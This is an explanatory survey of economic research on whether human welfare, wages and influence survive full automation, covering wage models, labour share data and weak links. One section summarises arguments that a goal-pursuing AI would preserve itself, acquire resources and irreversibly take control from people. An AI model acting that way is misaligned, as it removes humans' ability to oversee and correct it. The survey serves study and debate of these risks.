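# Human welfare and participation in a post-singularity economy

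## What it would mean for people to remain significant

A post-singularity economy is one that no longer needs human input to keep running and growing. No such economy exists, but economists and AI researchers study the idea because several companies are trying to build machines that could do all paid work, and because most people's incomes, and arguably much of their political influence, have so far depended on work that only people could do. If machines did that work instead, people might live very well on the proceeds. They might also live well but have no say in any decisions, or they might lose both their standard of living and their influence.

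Whether people would "still matter" in such an economy depends on which of four conditions is meant, since people can have some without the others. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them. Participation is doing work that others use or pay for. Influence is the ability to change what governments, firms and other institutions do. Necessity means that output or living standards would fall markedly if people stopped contributing. "Significance" can refer to participation, influence or necessity, so a claim that people will stay significant is incomplete unless it specifies which.

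| | Welfare | Participation | Influence | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner who votes | Yes, if the pension suffices | No | Some | No |
| Heir living on dividends | Yes | No | Some, through votes and money | No |
| Serf | Poor | Yes | Almost none | Yes, as a class |
| Hobby potter who sells a few bowls | Yes | Yes, slightly | None from the pottery | No |
| Well-kept pet | Yes | No | No | No |

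Serfs, the peasants whom medieval law bound to a lord's land, count against the hope that being needed protects people. A manor could not grow grain without its serfs, yet the lord still set the terms. The manor needed them only as a group, since any one serf could be replaced. The heir who lives on dividends is in the opposite position, because the economy needs the factories that generate the dividends but does not need the heir to do anything. The potter takes part in the economy because people eat from her bowls, but her customers would hardly notice if she stopped making them. A large part of the workforce could end up in her position. Fortune (2026) reports that Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, raises the possibility that future growth might not need many of today's jobs and that nobody will ever bother to automate them.

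*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the species as a whole, between biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and human agency. It points out that people could survive without keeping any real control over their collective future.

Influence is also a matter of degree, and people can lose it while keeping all their rights. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, take over nearly all remaining work and eventually outnumber human voters. People in that scenario can still vote but have little political power even as a bloc, which suggests that the pensioner's influence depends on who else can vote.

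The four conditions are distinct, but losing one can lead to losing another. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that once machines could sustain and expand an economy by themselves, humanity would lose its trade leverage over them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about human elites, who have always depended on other people's labour and would have less reason to keep democratic institutions if they no longer did. On either argument, people who were no longer needed would also lose influence, and perhaps later their welfare. The pensioner still has a vote although her own work is no longer needed, but she lives in a society that needs her grandchildren's work, and her vote may depend on that.

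### Transformative AI, AGI and the singularity

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), whose title uses a slang term for the probability of human extinction, defines transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. If firms used such AI, it would fully automate human labour, but machines being able to do a task doesn't mean that anyone will have them do it.

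Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. Growiec and Prettner define it as AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities across a wide range of tasks. They note that some researchers think it has already arrived, although its transformative economic effects have not. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work given enough computing resources. This definition is more useful for questions about work because it separates whether AI can do a job from how much that would cost. For example, if AI could teach a class but only at ten times a teacher's salary, teaching would count as feasible for AI, but the teacher would keep her job.

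"Singularity" has a strict mathematical sense and a looser economic one. In the mathematical sense, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose that output Y starts at 1 and grows according to

dY/dt = 0.03Y²

At the start this looks like an ordinary economy growing at 3 percent a year. But the growth rate is dY/dt divided by Y, which is 0.03Y, so it rises as output rises. Dividing both sides by Y² and integrating gives

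Y = 1/(1 − 0.03t)

and the denominator reaches zero when t = 1/0.03, after about 33 years. Output needs almost 17 years to double. It is ten times its starting level in year 30, a hundred times in year 33, and infinite four months after that. An economy growing at a steady 3 percent would by then be about 2.7 times its original size. Feedback of this sort could arise if output pays for research and research raises output. Carvalho cites a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which the automation of idea production yields infinite income per person in finite time.

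No physical economy can follow that curve all the way to infinite output. Production takes at least some energy, so producing infinite output from a finite energy supply would require the energy used per unit to fall to zero by the date of the singularity. Growiec and Prettner rule out the strict singularity as physically impossible, and list power supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation among the things that could slow AI well before then. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, is less worried about such limits. He calculates that the energy a computer needs for a given rate of computation has fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since the ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers. This is a good reason to think that growth could speed up for a long time before physical limits stop it.

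In the economic sense, an economy is post-singularity once it no longer needs human input, whatever its growth rate. Growiec and Prettner describe a state in which the global economy and civilisation can carry on without human input, and Nordhaus writes of people becoming "economically superfluous", meaning that they make no difference to economic performance. This is the sense that matters for what happens to people, because an economy could stop needing anyone while growing at 2 percent a year, and another could boom while every crucial step still depended on people.

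### Looking for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus also tested whether a singularity was approaching, using economic growth above 20 percent a year as the threshold. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. Its results depend on the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how readily firms swap one input for the other as relative costs change. If the elasticity is above one, computing takes over production as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, scarce labour limits growth, and better computers eventually stop making a difference to it.

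Nordhaus derived five signs from this to look for in US data, and added a sixth test of whether the statistics were missing productivity gains. He published the final article in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since continued the exercise with monthly updates. It keeps three of his six tests and adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation.

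| Sign | Nordhaus's result, US data to about 2015 | Stanford rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but a century or so away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: could go either way |
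| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics miss large productivity gains | Negative | Dropped: hard to measure |

The estimate of a century comes from extrapolating the rise in capital's share of income since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulations, economic growth passes 20 percent at about the point where that share reaches 80 percent. If the share kept rising at the same pace, the United States would reach that point around 2100, give or take twenty years. Nordhaus calls the exercise primitive, and a linear extrapolation is a weak guide to a process that is supposed to accelerate.

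The Stanford lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" in its twelve indicators on July 1, 2026. Two gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Even the two strong ratings deserve less weight, because the lab compares each series with its 2010 trend level, held flat. A share that keeps climbing at its old pace can therefore be rated strong. Later figures also fit a cautious reading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in November, puts US productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2 percent a year, the same as the average since 1947.

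Both sets of indicators mainly test for fast growth. An economy could stop needing people without growing fast, so most of the indicators might miss that change. Capital's share of income is the most likely to reflect it.

### Capital, wages and the labour share

Capital is property that produces income, such as factories, data centres, robots and shares in firms. People without capital live mainly on wages, and in standard economic theory a wage tends towards the value of what one more worker adds. If ten bakers make 500 loaves a day and an eleventh would bring that to 530, the eleventh is worth thirty loaves a day to the bakery, minus the cost of the flour. The owner will not pay more than that, and if rival bakeries are hiring, he cannot pay much less. If a machine can bake the same thirty loaves for less money, the owner will not pay a baker more than the machine costs. Restrepo's model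 examines the extreme case of this effect.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to human work. It matters for inequality because when it falls, income moves from a fairly even source, work, to a very uneven one, capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) explains that each person has only one brain, while a family can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on. The paper cites US figures for the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for holdings of public stock.

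Labour's share of US income has been falling for decades. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the labour share of nonfarm business at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and 53.7 percent in early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. (The lower figure in the Bureau's earlier *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* predates a revision of the national accounts.) For the economy as a whole, the Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58 percent in 1970. Economists blame cheap computing, globalisation, the rise of very large firms and the weakening of unions. Most of the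 decline came before modern AI, so the record low is poor evidence that AI is already displacing labour on a large scale.

Labour income can rise in absolute terms while labour's share of total income falls, because labour income is that share multiplied by the total. Suppose total income is 100 and the labour share is 60 percent, so workers receive 60. If the economy grows to 1,000 while the share drops to 10 percent, they receive 100, two thirds more than before. If the economy grows only to 500 with the same drop in share, they receive 50, which is less than before. Workers as a group gain whenever total income grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks.

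The United States has recently seen a mild version of this. The Hindustan Times reports that productivity has risen 66 percent since the end of 2000 and inflation-adjusted hourly compensation 25 percent, though part of the gap is due to different measures of inflation. According to the Bureau, real hourly compensation still grew by 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when the labour share hit its low. But it had fallen at an annual rate of 1.9 percent in the second quarter, so pay need not rise when labour's share falls.

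Nordhaus's simulation takes the same logic to an extreme. He holds the number of workers fixed, improves capital by 10 percent a year and sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, yet by year 80 wages are growing at 200 percent a year, because labour receives a tiny share of an enormous total income. At an elasticity of 1.25, machines replace workers imperfectly, so each worker still becomes more productive as machines multiply. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers in the same model, wages would not rise at all.

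*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) reports a still bolder claim, that if GDP became astronomically large, even a tiny share of it would be a fortune. The arithmetic is right, provided people hold a share at all, but the argument concerns only welfare. Influence depends partly on how much people have relative to others. Someone whose income doubles while everyone else's grows a thousandfold can buy better food and medicine but will be outbid for newspapers, lobbyists and land.

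### The assumption of no violent takeover

Most arguments about income, work and politics after full automation assume that AI neither kills people nor seizes everything they own. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka say openly that their conclusions about redistribution are for a world with "human-aligned" AI. Carvalho puts less weight on escaped superintelligence than on who controls the people who control the AI. The assumption is reasonable, because the labour share would not matter if everyone were dead, and what happens to people if AI stays obedient is already a hard question.

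Some researchers think that the condition will probably fail, or that full automation itself undermines it. Growiec and Prettner, who wrote the redistribution paper with Szkróbka, argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that we should expect some form of AI takeover once transformative AI exists. Their economic argument is that firms that keep slow human decision-makers in charge lose to firms that don't, so competition pushes owners to hand control to machines even when they would rather keep it. Their technical argument is that a system pursuing almost any open-ended goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, which can bring it into conflict with people over energy and raw materials. They expect such a takeover to be irreversible, with human survival depending on the goals the machines already had.

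People could also be in danger without being attacked. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes a machine economy whose resource use and waste would be hazardous to human life unless the leading autonomous companies coordinated to protect people for reasons unrelated to what people produce. In that scenario, people are exposed because they have already stopped being necessary to the economy.

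## What human work is worth once machines can do all of it

If machines can do every job and nobody uses them to seize people's property, a worker can earn at most the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. (Compute here means the computing resources that run AI systems, plus the energy and machinery those systems control.) Economists disagree about how high that cap would be and whether a person could live on it. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* argues carefully that wages would hold up, and it relies on few enough assumptions to check one at a time.

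### A model with only people and compute

Restrepo makes four assumptions. A finite amount of compute can do any task, though for some tasks the amount may be enormous. The supply of compute grows without limit. Markets are competitive, so a unit of labour or compute earns what one more unit adds to output. Only labour and compute are scarce, so doubling both doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

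The first assumption is stronger than necessary. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a commentary for the same conference volume, that output can grow without limit as long as AI can do enough of the tasks, even if it can never replace an athlete. The assumption about compute has some historical support. Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and about a thousandfold again by the early 2020s. The assumption that nothing else is scarce is the weakest of the four, and much of the disagreement about wages is over whether it holds.

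Restrepo classifies work by whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if, as output grows without limit, either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it must also grow without limit. Feeding people, producing energy and keeping order are likely examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples include crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and, probably, academic economics.

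Restrepo uses "bottleneck" to mean work the economy needs, whether people or machines do it. According to Benzell and Fradkin in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about his paper, people at the conference misunderstood the word to mean a small step that AI can't complete without a person, such as supplying a bank account number.

In a hypothetical economy that builds only cabins, each cabin is worth 100 and needs one day of carpentry and one day of wiring. AI can replace a day of either kind of work with 50 units of compute. Carpentry and wiring are both bottlenecks, because no amount of one can make up for a lack of the other.

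For any task i, the amount of work done is

X_i = L_i + Q_i/α_i

where L_i is the number of days that people put in, Q_i is the compute that firms devote to the task, and α_i is the compute needed to replace one day of human work. Multiplying by α_i gives

α_i X_i = α_i L_i + Q_i

and now both terms on the right are amounts of compute. An electrician's day counts as 50 units. Adding up all the tasks gives a single pool of Q + H, where Q is all the compute in the economy and H is all the human work, measured in units of compute. With constant returns, doubling the pool lets the economy double every task and so double its output. Output is therefore proportional to the pool:

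Y = A(Q + H)

Here A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. In the cabin economy, 100 units of compute build a cabin worth 100, so A is 1. The equation holds only once there is enough compute for machines to do part of every task, and Restrepo proves that the economy always reaches this point if all work is bottleneck work. A worker who can do several jobs moves to the one where replacing her would take the most compute, because that job pays her the most.

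The plus sign is the most important part of the equation because it makes machines perfect substitutes for people, as in the version of Nordhaus's model where wages never rise. Another machine adds its own output without changing the value of a worker's labor.

Suppose that the cabin economy has 100 people, half of them carpenters and half electricians, so that H is 5,000.

| | Compute of 5,000 | Compute of 495,000 |
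|---|---|---|
| Output | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Total wages | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Labour share | 50% | 1% |
| Wage per person | 50 | 50 |

Output grows fiftyfold and labour's share collapses, but each person earns exactly what they earned before.

The real world is a long way from even the middle column. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that, as of early 2023, the economy's computers could perform about 10²¹ in total. If doing a person's work takes roughly as much compute as their brain provides, doing the work of all 8 billion people would have taken at least 80,000 times the compute that existed then. Compute would have to double about 16 to 23 times to reach that level. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and labour's share would then be too small to measure.

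Supplementary work that stays with people adds another term to the equation, but that term is also capped. Suppose that replacing a potter for a day would also take 50 units of compute, and that she earns 40. No firm will automate her job, because the compute is worth 50 elsewhere. If her wage rose to 55, a firm would automate it. People keep such work only while their wages are below the value of the compute needed to replace them, so it can provide steady jobs, but its pay can't keep rising.

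### Why comparative advantage does not reserve essential work for people

The economist David Ricardo argued in the early nineteenth century that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't bill. Compute used for one job is unavailable for another, so there should always be some work worth leaving to people. This argument is right as far as it goes. Restrepo's wage is based on the same reasoning, with the electrician earning 50 because hiring her frees 50 units of compute.

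Once compute was plentiful, machines would not leave any essential task entirely to people. Suppose machines did all the carpentry and all 100 people did the wiring. The economy could then build at most 100 cabins a day, however much compute it added. If it had enough compute for 10,000 days of carpentry, 9,900 of them would be wasted. Firms could build more cabins by moving some of that compute into wiring, so machines would end up doing wiring as well.

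The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck work, so only work that doesn't need to expand can stay exclusively human. Restrepo notes that this is consistent with trade theory, because Ricardo's principle does not require both countries to specialise. A country much larger than its trading partner goes on producing both goods, and its costs set their relative price. In an economy full of AI, compute corresponds to the large country.

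Comparative advantage therefore gives people some job at a wage above zero, but it doesn't determine how high that wage is. If an electrician needs $60 a day to live and a day of her work saves $50 worth of compute, she can't support herself even though she has a comparative advantage in wiring.

### Whether wages fall as AI gets cheaper

In Restrepo's model, a wage tied to the cost of AI need not fall as AI keeps getting cheaper. Suppose better software halves the compute that every task takes. Replacing an electrician now takes 25 units instead of 50, which on its own would halve her wage. But a cabin now takes 50 units instead of 100, so each unit of compute yields twice as much and A doubles from 1 to 2. Her wage is 2 × 25 = 50, the same as before. When all work is bottleneck work and the compute needed for every task falls in the same proportion, the two effects cancel exactly.

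AI rarely improves at every job at the same rate. If software halves the compute needed for wiring but not for carpentry, a cabin takes 75 units of compute, 25 of them for wiring. An electrician then earns a third of a cabin a day, and a carpenter earns two thirds. Workers lose when AI improves faster at their own job than at others, and gain when the reverse is true.

Wages can also rise if AI does research. In an extension of the model, Restrepo multiplies output by a level of technology, which research raises. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and β measures how quickly. If compute grows at 10 percent a year and β is 2, his formulas give annual growth of 5 percent in technology and 15 percent in output. Technology multiplies the contribution of workers as well as that of compute, so wages would also grow at 5 percent, though Restrepo doesn't derive this himself. Labour's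 share of income would still shrink towards zero. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a similar result in a different model, where automating enough of the research makes wages grow rapidly along with output. They add that fixed resources would probably hold back both production and research eventually.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AI. He imagines a "no-AGI zone" where people work as they used to. If one in every hundred workers moved there, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, they would produce a hundredth of what the old economy produced, assuming constant returns. The old economy had no compute, so all of its output went to wages. The zone's output would therefore equal a hundredth of the old wage total.

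When these workers leave, the AI economy loses output equal to a hundredth of its current total wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, because somebody would already have made money by trying it. So the zone can't produce more than the rest of the economy loses, and current total wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

The proof covers only total wages, so some workers can still end up earning less. Suppose the cabin economy has 40 carpenters and 60 electricians. Without AI, they finish 40 cabins a day, and 20 electricians have no work. Each carpenter can demand nearly the full value of a cabin, 100 a day, while the electricians compete for too few jobs and earn next to nothing. Once compute is abundant, everyone earns 50. Total wages rise from 4,000 to 5,000 a day, but each carpenter's pay falls by half.

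The proof also starts from an economy with no compute, unlike today's. To keep producing as they do now, workers would have to take today's computers and machines into the zone with them. If AI firms had pushed up the price of that equipment, the workers could be worse off than they are now. Thompson and colleagues likewise think it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and their co-author Neil Thompson, which found that wages fell when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

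### When land or energy is scarce

The proof fails if people need something that labour and compute can't supply. Suppose an electrician earns 50 a day and needs a plot of land to live and work on. The plot used to rent for 10, but AI firms want it for data centres and solar panels and bid the rent up to 60. Her wage hasn't changed, but it no longer covers the rent. Moving to a no-AGI zone wouldn't help, because its occupants would also have to outbid the data centres for land.

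Benzell makes the same objection to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, cut some wood and make a knife, because a powerful AI might need the wood first.

Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage. He also argues that even if it didn't, his proof would still hold for wages and land rents added together, so people's income from everything other than compute would still rise. He adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

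The second reply is right about the total, but that doesn't help people without land. Suppose ten people each earn 50 in wages and each need one plot. If the rent on a plot rises from 10 to 60, wages and rents together rise from 600 to 1,100. If one of the ten owns all the plots, he collects the whole gain, and each of the other nine earns 10 less than the rent on a plot.

Besides land, Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals. They also question whether constant returns hold for consumption. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. Some goods have value only because others can't have them, and doubling the economy doesn't double the number of houses with the best view in town.

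These objections weaken the guarantee, though wages might still rise without one. Before working through the paper, Benzell, whose doctoral committee included Restrepo, gave a 70 percent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today. Afterward, he raised his estimate to 71 percent.

### Models in which wages collapse

Hanson's (2001) model in *Economic growth given machine intelligence* gives a much bleaker result. Computers first make people more productive and later replace them, much as carriages gave horses more to do before cars took over their work. Once a machine can substitute for a person, firms keep buying machines until the last one earns only enough to cover its cost. People who do the same work can't earn more than that, so if the price of computers halves every two years, wages do too.

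Hanson's example has the economy growing at 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent. After ten years on that path the economy is about ninety times larger, while a wage that started at 100 has dropped to about 3. He concludes that wages could well fall below what a person needs to survive, if machines need less. (People who owned a steady share of the capital would still get richer.)

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) comes close to the opposite conclusion. It proves that new technology raises the average wage if markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant, the interest rate doesn't rise, and capital goods such as machines don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Total wages are what remains of output after firms have paid for materials and capital. New technology adds to output, and if a machine costs no more to use than before, its owner can't absorb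 the gain, so it goes to labour. Some workers may still lose, but if people can switch freely between occupations, wages in different occupations move together and all workers gain.

Computers keep getting cheaper in Hanson's model, a condition under which Caselli and Manning expect wages to rise. Hanson instead forecasts starvation wages because he assumes diminishing returns. In his numerical example, doubling labour, computers and all other capital raises output by only about 70 percent. Caselli and Manning explain that this assumption usually stands for a scarce input the model leaves out, whose owners, rather than workers, may collect the gains from technology. Hanson adopted diminishing returns to stop growth from accelerating without end, and he doesn't identify a scarce input. His forecast is therefore only as convincing as the case that land, energy or some other input will run short.

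Korinek and Suh also find that wages collapse, even though their main model has no scarce resource. They rank tasks by how much compute each takes, and machines take them over in that order. While many tasks still need people, labour is scarce and a worker earns more than a machine. As those tasks run out, people crowd into the few remaining, until one more worker is worth no more than one more machine. In one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, total wages climb until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before machines reach 91 percent.

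The scenarios differ in how fast this happens. The dates in the two AGI scenarios come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
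| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left for people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output ends up growing at 18 percent a year while wages stay where they fell.

With all tasks automated, Korinek and Suh's economy produces A(K + L), which is Restrepo's equation with capital in place of compute, so the two models end in the same place even though their results appear to contradict each other. They differ in their starting point. Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values imply that the wage falls from about 1.4 at the outset to 0.5 at the end, a loss of almost two thirds. An economy with no automation would also pay 0.5, so workers end up at Restrepo's guaranteed minimum, having lost everything that working alongside capital had added to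 their pay. The return on capital roughly triples over the same period, which violates Caselli and Manning's condition about the interest rate.

The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs a scarce resource. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. After 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital, and with the parameter values from their main simulations, the wage eventually settles at 0.14 instead of 0.5.

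The models differ mainly on whether the other things people need to work or live stay as cheap as they were. If they do, wages hold up. If the owners of land, minerals or capital can charge more, wages can fall, in principle below subsistence. Trammell and Korinek, who study growth under full automation, similarly find that wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the kind of technical progress.

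This does not mean that automation is lowering wages now, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model also rise before they fall. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in the United States and eleven other rich countries more automation would still raise the average wage, even as it reduced labour's share of income. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in that share. The estimate is fragile because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which makes the result depend on the units in which they measure capital. It also assumes competitive markets and does not cover an economy where no task needs a person.

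### Smooth and jagged transitions

How painful the change would be depends on whether compute or software limits automation. Restrepo works out both cases, assuming that all work is bottleneck work.

If compute is what limits automation, software can do many jobs long before there is enough compute to make using it worthwhile. Firms first automate the tasks that take the least compute, and workers gradually move into tasks that take more. Workers' pay falls for a while as machines take over each task, then recovers once they have left it. The transition has no sudden jumps, and total wages rise throughout.

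If software is the constraint, compute is already plentiful and every breakthrough takes effect at once. In the cabin economy with 50 carpenters and 50 electricians, suppose software automates carpentry first. Machines can do unlimited carpentry, but the electricians can still wire only 50 cabins a day. Spare compute has no other use, so both it and the carpenters' labour are worth nothing. The electricians collect the full value of each cabin and earn 100 a day. When software then automates wiring too, the electricians' wage immediately drops to 50 and the carpenters' rises from nothing to 50.

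A real economy would have other uses for spare compute, so the swings would be smaller. But Restrepo proves that on this path, automating the last task that people with a particular skill can do always cuts their pay. Until then, they earned a premium because only they could do work that firms wanted to automate. Total wages can also fall for a time. A carpenter would end up with the same wage on either path, but on the jagged one she might first spend years earning almost nothing.

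Thompson and colleagues expect compute to hold back some tasks and software to hold back others. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, and current chip-making is close to atomic limits. These figures are old, and the graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, as they acknowledge. Better algorithms can also make up for slower progress in chips, though algorithms have theoretical limits too. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold gain.

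If both kinds of progress slowed, costs would rise in proportion to compute, and automation that was technically possible might not be profitable. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They think the economy could even settle at a point where compute stops growing. If that happened before machines had taken on part of every task, labour and compute would never become interchangeable, and people would keep earning a premium for work that was too expensive to automate.

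## Whether some work stays with people

People might still have work even if machines become very capable, for two reasons. The economy might depend on some task that machines can't do, or customers might want a person to do a job that a machine could do just as well. Electricians who rewire old houses are protected for now because the work is hard for machines to do. Fans might go on paying to watch human footballers even if robots played better.

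### Weak links

Suppose a carpenter needs ten hours to make a chair, and a machine can now do nine hours of that work instantly and for free. In ten hours she can make ten chairs instead of one, but no more than that however fast the machine is, because each chair still takes an hour of her time. Economists call the remaining hour a weak link, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Their usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) retells it.

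Weak links might explain why computers haven't already transformed economic growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP. Computers do an enormous amount of work, but so cheaply that it makes up only a small share of spending.

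How much a weak link matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here applies to tasks instead of to labour and computers. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of all the others still produce only a finite output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value of 0.3. They then ask what would happen if machines could do some group of tasks in unlimited quantities. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

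(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The gains are surprisingly small unless σ is close to one.

| Tasks with unlimited output | Share of costs | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software now does | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 14% | 50% | 238% |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by less than a fifth. But their formula holds the output of all the other tasks fixed, which is like assuming that the joiner goes home for her nine free hours. She makes ten chairs only because she spends those hours on the part the machine can't do, and if she went home she would still make one. Some accountants and programmers would surely move into the remaining work, so the true gain would be larger.

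### How long weak links could slow growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones also showed how weak links could prevent runaway growth. In their model, people and machines don't get better at particular tasks, and growth comes from machines taking over more of them. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, describe the version that is best for workers. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and people stay essential to the rest, wages and output can keep growing together. At 1 percent a year, for example, people would still have about 37 percent of their tasks after a century and would never run out of them. Growth can explode only if machines take over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

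In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines also improve, and automation leads to more automation. Higher output pays for more research, which improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. They run the model with machines improving as they have across US private business since 1950, and again with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
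|---|---|---|
| Machines' productivity growth minus people's | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes in the distant future | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

In the private-business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. Jones concludes more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

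Many AI researchers find these forecasts far too slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti forecast.

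There is good reason to doubt Jones and Tonetti's dates. To estimate how fast automation has proceeded, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic" measurement. They estimate that in private business, machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 points a year. If the true rate of automation was half the rate based on ChatGPT's answers, that estimate drops to at least 0.1 points. Their paper is also a preliminary draft, and they warn that its numbers may change.

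Past automation is also an imperfect guide because a machine such as a combine harvester can't learn another job, such as driving a lorry. An AI that could learn most jobs might take over many weak links at about the same time, which would make even the computer industry a poor comparison. The weak-link argument still shows that automating 90 percent of tasks can have much smaller effects than automating all of them, but it doesn't establish how long the last 10 percent will take to automate.

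The high cost of automating some tasks may not preserve human work for very long either. Korinek and Juelfs consider a worker who needs only $1,000 to survive and whose most valuable task would cost $1 billion to automate. If the cost of automating it halved every two years, it would fall below $1,000 in about 40 years.

### Why labour's share can recover

While people still do an essential task, better machines can raise labour's share of income. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, one done by machines and the other by people, and σ is 0.5. Output is 100, split equally between workers and machine owners. If the machines become ten times as productive, output rises to 182, of which workers receive 165 and owners 17. Workers' share rises because machine work is now so plentiful that an extra unit is worth very little, while human work has become relatively scarce.

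This force pulls against automation itself, which moves income from workers to owners whenever a machine takes over a new task. Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business suggest that the two forces have nearly balanced. Machines did about 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, but labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 percent. (The estimates of tasks again come from ChatGPT.)

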